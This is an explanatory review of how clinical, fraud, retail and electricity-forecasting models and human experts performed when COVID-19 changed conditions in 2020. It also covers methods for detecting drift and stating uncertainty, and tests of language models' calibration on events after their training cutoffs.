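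Retraining could also make models worse. Andonov and colleagues added data from the first wave to the training set and found that both retrained models did worse than the old ones from June to September 2020. The neural network's AUROC was 0.747 with the first-wave data and 0.907 without it. The researchers conclude that hospitals should not retrain too early when a change may be temporary. That advice is sensible, and the economists who left the pandemic months out of their data had a similar concern. But first-wave patients made up only 2% of the expanded training set, and the retrained neural network was already worse on held-out cases from its own training period, so some of the decline probably came from unstable training.

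### When patients receive less care

The model at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer center missed more patients instead of raising more alarms. It estimates the chance that an outpatient with cancer will die within 180 days. If the estimate is 10% or more, the model prompts the doctor to consider talking with the patient about the care they would want near the end of life.

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 appointments. Before March 2020, the model missed 41.0% of the cases it should have flagged. From June to December 2020, it missed 57.5%. Unlike positive predictive value, this miss rate does not change simply because deaths become rarer or more common, and overall mortality was similar in both periods.

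The model uses 159 items from the previous six months of a patient's records, including laboratory results. During the pandemic, more patients saw their doctors by video or phone, and the share of appointments with no recent laboratory tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for patients without tests and 14.0% for those with them. Before the pandemic, patients without tests may have been mostly healthier ones. In 2020, some sick patients also went without tests, so their records looked like those of healthy patients. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) makes the same point about patients who avoided hospitals and doctors' offices.

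This is a concept shift, because the same gap in a patient's records now meant something different. A doctor who knew that the clinic had moved its appointments online would have had an obvious reason to doubt the gap's usual meaning, but the model had no input that described the change.

Missing tests probably don't explain the whole drop in the share of appointments that the model marked as high-risk, which fell by 6.5 percentage points, from 34.7% to 28.2%. If nearly all high-risk appointments before the pandemic involved patients with recent tests, about 42% of the patients with tests were high-risk. If another 6.4% of patients then had no recent tests, the high-risk share would fall by only about 2.7 points, unless those patients were sicker than average.

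The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that the model's overall discrimination and calibration did not markedly decline. Discrimination could stay stable despite the extra misses because AUROC hardly changes when most patients' scores fall by a similar amount. A hospital that monitored only AUROC could therefore have overlooked a change that affected many patients.

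Models that rely less on recent care may be less prone to this kind of error. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a lung cancer model that uses only information available at diagnosis. When tested on later patients, it stayed calibrated without adjustment and had an AUROC of 0.840. The two cancer models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

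### Models that held up

Some models showed little or no decline. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied neural networks for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a center for heart disease and diabetes. They trained the models on data up to 2017 at one hospital and 2018 at the other, then tested them on later years through 2021.

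AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any condition at either hospital. For kidney injury at the community hospital, for example, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but this did not significantly change a measure that weighs the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones. Alerts did not surge as they did at the American hospitals.

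One possible reason is that the researchers removed inputs that appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, such as tests ordered only for high-risk patients, so their models could not copy doctors' suspicions as the Epic model may have. However, they compared whole years, and an average for 2020 could hide a few bad weeks in spring. The study also used past records rather than live alerts, and most of its authors worked for the company that developed the models.

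*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) tested a model in live use in Amsterdam, with its output hidden from doctors. The model predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria, so that doctors can skip the test for patients at low risk. Its training data included no COVID-19 patients, but 328 of the 3,035 emergency visits in the study involved the disease. The model's average AUROC was 0.78, in line with earlier tests, and the researchers found no drift.

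The study ran from October 2021 to September 2022, long after the first wave, so it shows that the model could cope with COVID-19 patients but not whether it could have coped with the sudden changes of spring 2020. The study could also have missed a moderate decline in performance, because there were only about 250 visits a month and the monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without triggering a warning.

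### How large and how sudden the declines were

| System | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | Share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%; accuracy not measured | Within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case |
| Veterans score | Positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, mostly because outcomes became rarer | Largest step mostly before the lockdowns |
| Munich surgical models | AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.05; average precision fell by half or more | Sudden, then mostly recovered |
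| Cancer mortality model | Share of cases missed rose from 41.0% to 57.5% | Measured over June–December 2020 |
| Delirium, sepsis and kidney injury models | No significant change in AUROC | Yearly figures only |
| Blood-culture model | No drift found | Measured from October 2021 |

Only the Munich studies measured a sudden loss of accuracy in the first wave, and their results were based on very few deaths. The cancer model had the most serious decline, but the figures for June to December do not show how quickly it happened. These six systems are not a random sample. Researchers may be more likely to study a model after something has gone wrong, while a company has more reason to publish evidence that its models are stable.

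Slow changes in ordinary times could lower a model's performance as much as the first wave did in Munich. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, the aging sepsis model's AUROC had fallen by 0.090 by 2017–2019, while similar models predicting death, long stays and the need for a ventilator had smaller declines.

Clinical prediction models can also fail suddenly without a pandemic. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites research on an intensive-care database in which a new records system in 2008 coincided with sudden drops in the AUROC of models predicting death. The hospital had changed how it recorded patients, though the patients themselves had presumably not changed overnight. Doctors may have found the new system harder to use, but they would still have been able to recognize a dying patient.

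Models built during the pandemic could also go out of date, even when their training data was recent. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* reports on a model that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients. When its training data ended in October, the model did worse on patients from November and December than it had in a test that mixed patients from all months.

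### Doctors' and nurses' accuracy in the same months

Judging whether these models failed more abruptly than experts requires knowing how well clinicians predicted the same outcomes before and during the pandemic, but few studies measured this. The best evidence comes from triage, in which nurses decide how urgently each emergency patient needs care.

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. Nurses placed each patient in one of five levels, using written rules and their own judgment. The researchers compared that level with the care the patient later needed. They counted a level that was too low as undertriage and one that was too high as overtriage.

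| Year | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 65.8% | 3.1% | 31.1% |
| 2017 | 66.7% | 3.3% | 30.0% |
| 2018 | 67.7% | 3.4% | 28.9% |
| 2019 | 68.0% | 3.3% | 28.7% |
| 2020 | 70.8% | 3.5% | 25.7% |

The nurses' accuracy rose in 2020, and undertriage, the more dangerous error, hardly changed. After adjusting for differences between patients, Sax and colleagues still found that, compared with other years, 2020 had less overtriage and a similar rate of undertriage.

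However, the nurses may not have become better at triage. There were 16% fewer visits than in 2019, and if people with minor problems stayed away, the nurses saw fewer of the patients who are easiest to overtriage. The researchers also judged many cases by how many types of test and treatment the patient received. Laboratory tests counted, so routine COVID-19 testing could have made some overcautious decisions look correct. A yearly average can also hide a short failure, as in the German study of models. If the nurses' accuracy had dropped from 70% to 50% for one month, the yearly figure would have fallen by less than two percentage points.

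COVID-19 was harder to diagnose when it was new. *Clinical Prediction of Coronavirus Disease-2019* (Aisenberg and Hwang, 2020) reports a study in which 82 doctors and 20 people without medical training read descriptions of 20 patients at a Houston hospital and predicted their COVID-19 test results. The doctors' predictions were correct 69% of the time for patients from the first ten days of the hospital's COVID-19 work, 45% for those from the next 40 days and 73% for those from the following month.

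The apparent sudden failure and recovery must come from differences between the cases, because the doctors' knowledge was about the same for every case. All the participants answered between June and August 2020, after the last of these patients had come in. Only one of the six early patients had tested positive, compared with six of the nine in the middle group, so someone who answered "negative" every time would have been correct for 83% of the early patients and 33% of the middle ones. Over all 20 patients, that strategy would have scored 50%, compared with 59% for the doctors and 52% for the laypeople.

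The researchers chose patients whose results had been unusually hard to predict. Still, the doctors' small advantage over laypeople suggests that their general medical training helped little with a new disease. Experience made no significant difference either. Doctors at least five years out of medical school got 61% right, and more recent graduates got 58%.

Clinicians in Sweden seem to have done better in a more ordinary mix of patients. *Comparison of clinician diagnosis of COVID-19 with real time polymerase chain reaction* reports that they correctly classified 78% of people who tested positive and 93% of those who tested negative. These figures come from diagnosis codes in medical records, and some clinicians may have known the test result when they entered the code.

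In *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, Auerbach, Astik and colleagues (2023) had pairs of trained clinicians review the records of 257 patients admitted to eight American medical centers with suspected COVID-19 between February and July 2020. The reviewers looked for missed or delayed diagnoses of any kind and found errors in 36 cases (14%). Fourteen patients were harmed or died as a result.

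Errors were more common when the pandemic had interfered with care, for example when distancing rules limited a physical examination. They occurred in 18 of 61 such cases and in 18 of the other 196. After adjusting for other problems, such as poor history taking, Auerbach and colleagues no longer found a significant link. But their estimate was too imprecise to rule out that pandemic-related problems more than doubled the risk of an error. The study has no comparison group from before the pandemic, so it cannot show whether doctors had become less accurate.

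These four studies cover triage and diagnosis, whereas the Veterans, surgical and cancer models predict what will happen to a patient later. The closest human equivalent to those predictions would be a doctor's estimate of the patient's chance of dying or needing hospital care. A hospital could have collected these estimates by asking doctors before they saw the model's score, but it would have had to start before the pandemic.

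## Fraud, retail and electricity systems during COVID-19

Payment, grocery and power companies often find out much sooner than hospitals whether a prediction was right. A cardholder can answer a fraud alert within minutes, and a grid operator knows a day's electricity demand by the next morning. Electricity records in particular give precise figures on how much accuracy models lost and how soon they recovered it. Figures on the people who worked alongside the models are much rarer.

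### How a fraud model scores a payment

A card company's fraud model compares each payment with the customer's past behavior. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes American Express's model, a sequence of more than 1,000 decision trees. The trees check, for example, whether the customer has visited the store in the last six months and whether the amount is unusually high. The model outputs a probability of fraud. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the company declines the payment and texts the customer.

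In this type of model, called gradient boosting, each tree adds to or subtracts from a running score, z, and the probability of fraud is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the score starts at −7, a probability of about 1 in 1,100. A new store adds 2, an unusually large amount adds 1.5, and an online purchase by someone who normally shops in person adds 1.5. Any one of these alone leaves the probability below 1%. All three raise the score to −2 and the probability to 12%, which is enough to block the payment if the threshold is 10%.

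Few honest customers would have set off all three warnings at once in 2019, but many did in March 2020 because they were stocking up on groceries from online stores they had never used.

Fraud also became harder to distinguish from ordinary spending. Panelists in American Banker's *Fraud and Security* described both moving online from March 2020. Suppose that 20% of honest payments and 60% of fraudulent ones used to be online, which made online payments three times as common among frauds. If those shares rise to 60% and 90%, online payments are only 1.5 times as common among frauds. A model that isn't retrained still uses the old ratio and blocks too many honest customers. A thief's large online grocery order also now looks like everyone else's, so if staff set the system to allow such orders, it allows the thief's too.

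### What American Express and the banks reported

American Express had planned to finish introducing a new fraud model, Gen X, by March 2020. Then lockdowns began, and many of the model's assumptions stopped making sense, so the modeling team decided to overhaul it. Meanwhile, other staff watched for problems and manually overrode the alerts that the existing model was likely to raise for certain types of payment.

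The overhaul took nearly a year instead of about three months, partly because the company could not get enough cloud computing capacity, and testing one new idea took up to a month. Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in November 2020 and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021.

The staff could therefore respond to the change long before the new model was ready. They also had experience diagnosing the existing model's errors. In October 2019, a team worked out in about an hour why it was declining cards at a music festival. But Tech Brew gives no false-alarm rates or fraud losses, so it is unclear how many legitimate payments the overrides kept from being declined or how many fraudulent ones they let through.

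New America adds that the company found the problem with Gen X in testing, before the model could flood customers with alerts. It also suggests that fraud models may have wrongly flagged more low-income customers, who had been more likely to pay cash in stores and so had less history of buying online. This is plausible, but the article gives no measurements.

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (*How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). The banks classed the effect only as small or large, and the question covered all uses of machine learning, from fraud detection to customer service.

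Most of the banks in the survey did not report any harm, which is a useful corrective to news stories, since these tend to cover failures. However, the banks were judging their own models, and some may not have checked closely. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) points out that traditional models also needed recalibrating, so the damage was not unique to machine learning. None of the banks said that the pandemic had made machine learning less important to them.

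Purchases by AI agents could cause a similar problem for fraud models. An agent may visit dozens of online stores in a minute and buy from one its owner has never used. A model trained on human shopping could flag that as fraud. If the company relaxed its rules for agents, criminals could use agents too.

### Instacart's stock predictions

The American grocery delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether a store has each item in stock. Vanian (2020) reported in the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a metric for evaluating the model began to fall in mid-March 2020 and dropped from 93% to 61%.

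The metric probably did not measure the accuracy of the model's predictions, so this is a less clear case of abrupt failure than it looks. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* gives almost the same numbers, a fall from above 90% to 60%, for Instacart's "found rate", the share of ordered items that the company's shoppers find on the shelf. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* also describes a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found.

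The found rate falls when shelves are empty, even if the predictions are perfect. If a model correctly gives flour a 60% chance of being in stock and customers order it anyway, shoppers will find it 60% of the time. Instacart acknowledges in a later post that the gap between predicted and actual availability grew, so the model did get worse. But the company does not say how large the gap was, so it is unknown how much of the fall was due to the model.

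The recovery is just as hard to interpret. Vanian reported that the metric was back to about 85% by June 2020, and Progressive Grocer later reported a found rate above 90%. Instacart had changed its model, but it had also begun hiding items that were probably out of stock. Suppose a store lists 60 items with a 90% chance of being available and 40 with a 30% chance. If customers order all of them equally often, the found rate is 66%. Hiding the 40 scarce items raises it to 90% without improving the predictions.

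When conditions shift, Instacart now changes the threshold for showing an item, because its models adapt only after many new observations. This is faster than retraining, but if the threshold is too high, customers cannot order items that are on the shelf.

Other reports from retail contain less evidence. VentureBeat interviewed an executive at the consultancy Capgemini, who described a frozen-food company and a large retailer struggling to forecast sales a year into the pandemic. Both were Capgemini clients, so the firm had a commercial reason to emphasize the problem. The article doesn't report how large the forecast errors were.

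### The trade-off between recent data and more data

Instacart also shortened the period of past data that its model used. Vanian reports a cut from several weeks to at most ten days, while Instacart itself reports a cut from 30 days to one week or even three days. A shorter period lets the model adapt faster, but it makes the estimates noisier because they are based on fewer observations.

Suppose shoppers look for an item twice a day, and a simple model estimates its availability as the share of recent attempts that succeeded. Availability is steady at 90% and then suddenly drops to 50%. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of the estimate in percentage points.

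| Window | While steady at 90% | Three days after the drop | Ten days after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 days | 7 | 29 | 11 |
| 30 days | 4 | 36 | 27 |

The best window shrinks from 30 days before the drop to three days just after it, and a week later it has grown to ten days. To choose the right window, a company has to know that conditions have changed and roughly when.

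Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that retraining on recent data alone could make forecasts less accurate. They trained neural networks on electricity demand in 12 American and European regions from 2018 to 2019, then tested them on the first half of May 2020. Errors ranged from 6.6% in Boston to 22.7% in France, compared with a typical 2% to 4% before the pandemic. When they retrained the networks on only the latest two and a half months, the error in France fell to 8.3%, but errors rose in seven of the 12 regions and more than doubled in Boston.

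Adding Apple and Google data on people's movements reduced the error in every region. The best version also learned from several regions at once, which gave it more examples without using older data. Its errors were between 1.6% and 5.2%. The movement data, which described the change in behavior, therefore helped much more than recent data of the kind the models already used.

### Electricity demand in France

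*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) has the most detailed comparison of models. All three researchers worked for the French electricity company EDF. EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalized additive model, which adds up the separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. The researchers trained such a model on data from 2012 to August 2019 and compared it with several models that kept adapting.

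One of the adaptive methods was the Kalman filter, which corrects the model's coefficients after every new observation. In its simplest form:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (actual demand − old estimate)

K = P / (P + σ²)

Here P is the uncertainty about the current estimate and σ² is the normal noise in demand. Suppose the estimate is 60 gigawatts, actual demand is 50, and σ² is 9. If P is 1, K is 0.1 and the estimate falls only to 59. If the researchers mark the start of lockdown as a break and raise P to 81, K becomes 0.9 and the estimate falls to 51 at once.

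The table shows average errors as a percentage of demand. The degradation ratio compares the first month of lockdown with the period before it.

| Model | Sept 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (past demand only) | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% | 1.3 |
| Standard additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% | 3.5 |
| Additive model, more weight on recent data | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% | 3.1 |
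| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% | 2.9 |
| Kalman filter with the break marked | 1.26% | 2.73% | 1.62% | 2.2 |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% | 2.0 |

ARIMA had the lowest ratio only because its forecasts were already poor. The standard model's error more than tripled, and from mid-April to early June it was still more than twice its old level. In that period, the error of the combination, which gave more weight to models that had recently done well, was almost back to normal. These figures are averages over several weeks, so they do not give an exact date of recovery.

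Much of the improvement came from people's knowledge of what was happening. Marking the break cut the Kalman filter's first-month error by about a quarter. The researchers also adjusted one model using data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. On the first two days of the French lockdown, its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the adjusted model's error had risen to 6.09%.

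Another approach treated every day as a Saturday, since closed offices had made weekday demand resemble weekend demand. On its own, this rule did badly because it predicted too little demand. The other models predicted too much, so adding the rule to the combination lowered the error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

The researchers chose these methods after seeing how lockdown had changed demand, so their results may be better than a forecaster could have achieved in March 2020. They also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts. A later competition was a stricter test because participants had to submit each day's forecast before knowing the outcome. It covered an undisclosed place in January and February 2021, and two of the same researchers won it with a similar approach.

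*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) reports that even a simple correction reduced a neural network's average error during the competition period by 57%. The network was trained on data from before 2020, and the correction adjusted its forecasts using its errors over the latest 24 hours of available data.

### Frozen and adaptive models elsewhere

*Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an even larger difference at one group of buildings in Melbourne. The researchers trained models on three months of hourly electricity use, then either froze them or updated them after every new reading. The table shows average errors in kilowatt-hours for models given only past electricity use and the time.

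| Method | Before lockdown | First lockdown | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen boosted trees | 19.1 | 188.6 | 9.9 |
| Frozen neural network | 11.7 | 87.4 | 7.5 |
| Same network, updated hourly | 7.9 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| Network designed for continual learning | 5.8 | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| Repeating the last hour's value | 53.7 | 50.6 | 0.9 |

Both frozen models went from far better than the naive rule to clearly worse. The boosted trees' error in lockdown was larger than the site's three-year average electricity use of 160, probably because use had risen beyond the range of their training data. A company would normally train on more than three months of data, so this result may exaggerate how badly a frozen model would do in practice.

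At 10 of the 13 sites, the best model had a smaller forecasting error during the first lockdown than before it, because electricity use varied less. A model updated hourly could benefit from this steadier pattern soon after the initial change.

The most accurate model in normal times may lose more accuracy than others when conditions change. Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting*, compared three types of neural network on Portuguese electricity demand. The least accurate in 2019, with an error of 2.24% against 2.00% for the best, lost much less accuracy than the other two in spring 2020. The researchers suggest that it had fitted the old patterns less closely and so depended on them less. The result could also be chance, since the comparison covered only three networks and one shock.

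*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) found that even when given the French and German lockdown dates in hindsight, a model had difficulty capturing the temporary drop in demand. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) treats the energy crisis of winter 2022–23 as another break in French electricity demand.

### Human corrections to electricity forecasts

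Obst and colleagues report that errors of around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown meant that experts had to correct the French grid forecasts. The paper does not report how accurate the corrected forecasts were.

Chen and colleagues studied forecasts that grid operators had manually adjusted before publishing. On a sample of days in April 2019, California's grid operator overestimated demand by 1.28%. A year later, after more than a month of lockdown, it overestimated demand by 5.39%. The degradation ratio is 4.2, compared with 3.5 for an uncorrected model of the type EDF uses. The two ratios come from different grids and weeks, so they do not show that manual adjustments made the forecasts worse, but the adjustments clearly had not solved the problem in California.

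German forecasts were 3.51% too low in April 2019 and 2.49% too high in April 2020, so the error changed direction but became smaller. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present both places as examples of larger errors.

Forecasters in New England noticed early on that the new demand pattern resembled a snow day's, when schools close and many people stay home, according to T&D World's *ISO New England Sees COVID-19 Demand Decline, Makes Changes* (2020). The comparison is like the French researchers' Saturday rule, and it gave the forecasters a starting point before they had much data. They also revised the published forecast during the day if demand differed from what they expected, according to ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

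These forecasters normally combined nearly a dozen models. ISO New England's *ISO-NE produces weekly analysis of estimated impact of COVID-19 on consumer demand* describes how they stopped giving new data to one of them when the pandemic began, so that it would keep predicting what demand would have been without the pandemic. They used the difference between its forecasts and actual demand to estimate the effect of lockdown. Comparing its errors with those of the published forecasts would also show how much the forecasters and the updated models together improved accuracy, but not how much of the improvement came from the forecasters.

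## Whether models and experts know that they are failing

Knowing that one is failing takes three abilities: stating lower confidence about a strange case, detecting that the whole stream of cases has changed, and telling someone who can act. A forecaster can have one without the others. The nurses at Michigan complained about the number of sepsis alerts, though they may not have known which ones were wrong. A model that scores patients one at a time might report lower confidence for an unusual patient, but it keeps no count of past alerts, so it cannot detect a surge unless someone adds a program to count them.

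### Why a classifier can be sure about a strange case

Suppose a model estimates the probability of a bacterial infection from a single blood test, x. In the training data, results ran from 3 to 7, and most patients above 5 had an infection. A logistic regression fitted to them might give

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

The formula gives a 50% chance of infection for a result of 5, 88% for 6 and 98% for 7. Suppose a patient then has a result of 20, perhaps because of a new disease or a faulty machine. No patient in the training data was anything like this one, but the formula gives a chance of only about one in ten trillion that the patient has no infection. It calculates the probability from how far the result is above or below the dividing line at 5, without measuring how different the patient is from past patients.

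Many neural networks have the same problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, a common type made up of linear pieces. Far enough from the data, a single linear piece applies, and confidence almost always rises toward 100%, as in the blood test. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a "none of the above" class that receives the probability far from the training data. This would catch the result of 20, but it would miss a new disease that gives patients a result of 6.5, because that result looks ordinary even though it now means something else.

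*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty, using text, advertising data, and images distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Calibration worsened with every method as the data moved further from what the networks were trained on. In the simplest test, networks using most of the methods gave confident answers about images that belonged to none of the classes they knew.

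One popular correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a constant chosen on ordinary cases. In the blood test example, dividing by 2 lowers the probability at 7 from 98% to 88%, but at 20 the stated chance of error is still only about one in three million. In the experiments, temperature scaling worked for small shifts but much less well for large ones, and on the shifted advertising data it was worse than no correction. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. This is probably because networks that disagree about an unfamiliar case produce a less confident average, just as human experts do when their forecasts are pooled.

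### Detecting unfamiliar cases and changed streams

Out-of-distribution detectors score how unfamiliar each case is, so that a system can withhold its prediction or refer the case to a person. It is hard to decide which unfamiliar cases to flag, because a good classifier can still label some of them correctly, such as a photograph of a dog in fog. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes "full-spectrum" tests, which address this by requiring a detector to accept distorted pictures of familiar things and still flag things the model has never learned.

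*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that training a network to be uncertain about outliers helped it flag most new kinds of object, but could significantly reduce its accuracy on distorted pictures of familiar ones. *TASTE* (2026) found that how well detectors worked varied substantially between datasets, types of corruption and kinds of shift. A detector that works on blurred images may therefore miss other changes.

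A change can be easier to detect across many cases than in a single case, because small signs add up. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and normally sees alerts for 9 of them a day. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 3. Alerts for 21 patients in a day, the rate that American hospitals reached in spring 2020, would be strong evidence that something had changed, even if no single patient looked unusual.

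A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the cases look the same as before. Detecting one requires comparing predictions with outcomes, which can be slow. The cancer model at Pennsylvania predicts death within 180 days, so a full check of its errors takes about six months.

Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks will raise about 26 in ten years. If a real regime shift comes once a decade, staff may have learned to ignore the alarm by then.

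### Intervals based on past errors

Conformal prediction gives almost any model intervals that are guaranteed to contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Suppose a hospital has 99 past forecasts of daily admissions, for days the model did not train on. Staff rank the errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 12 patients, so they state each new forecast as plus or minus 12. If the new day is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is 12 or less. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but its intervals are wider.

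The condition that the new day is like the old ones is called exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are very common. If a shift doubles the typical error and errors follow a bell curve, the hospital's 90% intervals will cover only about 59% of outcomes. The intervals will stay the same width until staff recalculate them from new errors.

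Even a change in the mix of patients can break the guarantee. Suppose the intervals cover 95% of outcomes for easy cases and 75% for hard ones. With three easy cases for every hard one, overall coverage is 90%, but if the proportions reverse, it falls to 80%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes both this effect and the opposite one, in which a shift toward easier cases makes intervals needlessly wide. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee also fails when some diagnoses become more common. Recalibrating on new, representative cases can restore the guarantee, but a hospital may not have such cases early in an epidemic.

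Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks from a company's supply chain, such as predicting an order's payment terms. Lee trained boosted-tree models on data up to January 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July, and tested them on later months. Each forecast was a set of possible answers that should have contained the right one 90% of the time. On three tasks, that rate fell to between 12% and 22%, while on another it stayed at 99.9%. On the tasks that failed badly, the sets shrank as the rate fell, so the forecasts appeared more certain as they became less reliable.

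The pandemic may not have caused all of this. Two of the three worst models relied mainly on a document number, and later orders would have had new numbers even without the pandemic. But the losses were far smaller in a comparison using data from 2018 and 2019, when later orders would also have had new numbers.

Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, including the one that lost almost no coverage. The data had changed in every task, but the test results gave no useful indication of how much harm would follow. Lee also tried a method that enlarges the prediction sets after misses. This restored much of the lost coverage on the three worst tasks, but for one of them the sets then contained at least 74% of the 459 possible answers, which made them almost useless as forecasts.

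### Language models' confidence about later events

Language models can state their uncertainty, but their stated confidence is often too high. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All the questions closed after the models' training cutoffs, and Nel prompted the models to be calibrated.

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
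|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |

A calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10% of the time in the last column. Nel also reports that GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning, was by far the worst calibrated, but this is probably due to a scoring problem. Models were supposed to give the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2's results imply that it answered "no" to most questions, yet it gave a figure below 50% only once. It was apparently giving its confidence in its own answer, which some of Nel's calibration measures treat as confidence in "yes". The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy is a better measure, and at about 15 points it is similar to Qwen's.

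Other models from 2025 were also overconfident about events they rated as likely. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but its accuracy dropped sharply above that. OpenAI's o3 was closer to calibrated when researchers asked it for a direct prediction.

A training cutoff does not always produce a sudden failure. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested models without access to the news on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They compared questions resolved by the end of 2024 with those resolved from the end of June 2025 onward. Some of the models had cutoffs after June 2025, so the clearest test is Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was March 2025. Its Brier score improved from 0.211 on the earlier questions to 0.183 on the later ones. Always forecasting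 the later questions' average rate of "yes" would have scored 0.216. The large jump in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* may not have appeared here because the models did not remember how most of these markets had turned out.

These tests are only indirect evidence about regime shifts, because a model's information gets older after its cutoff even if the world changes little. The models also had to answer from memory.

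### Saying "I don't know"

A model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge can decline to answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models recognize these limits, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation in a given month. Models chose among several values and, in a separate question, stated whether they knew the answer or were guessing. The researchers measured knowledge only on questions where repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer, so guessing would get about 27% right.

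Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts up to early 2023. GPT-5 instead understated its knowledge. It answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts, and it was right 61% of the time even when it denied knowing a fact. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. A model's statement that it does not know something may therefore depend more on the wording of the prompt than on what the model knows.

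Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked each model about events after its knowledge appeared to end. Gemma 3-4B declined 13% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. Declining often is useful only if the model still answers questions it can get right.

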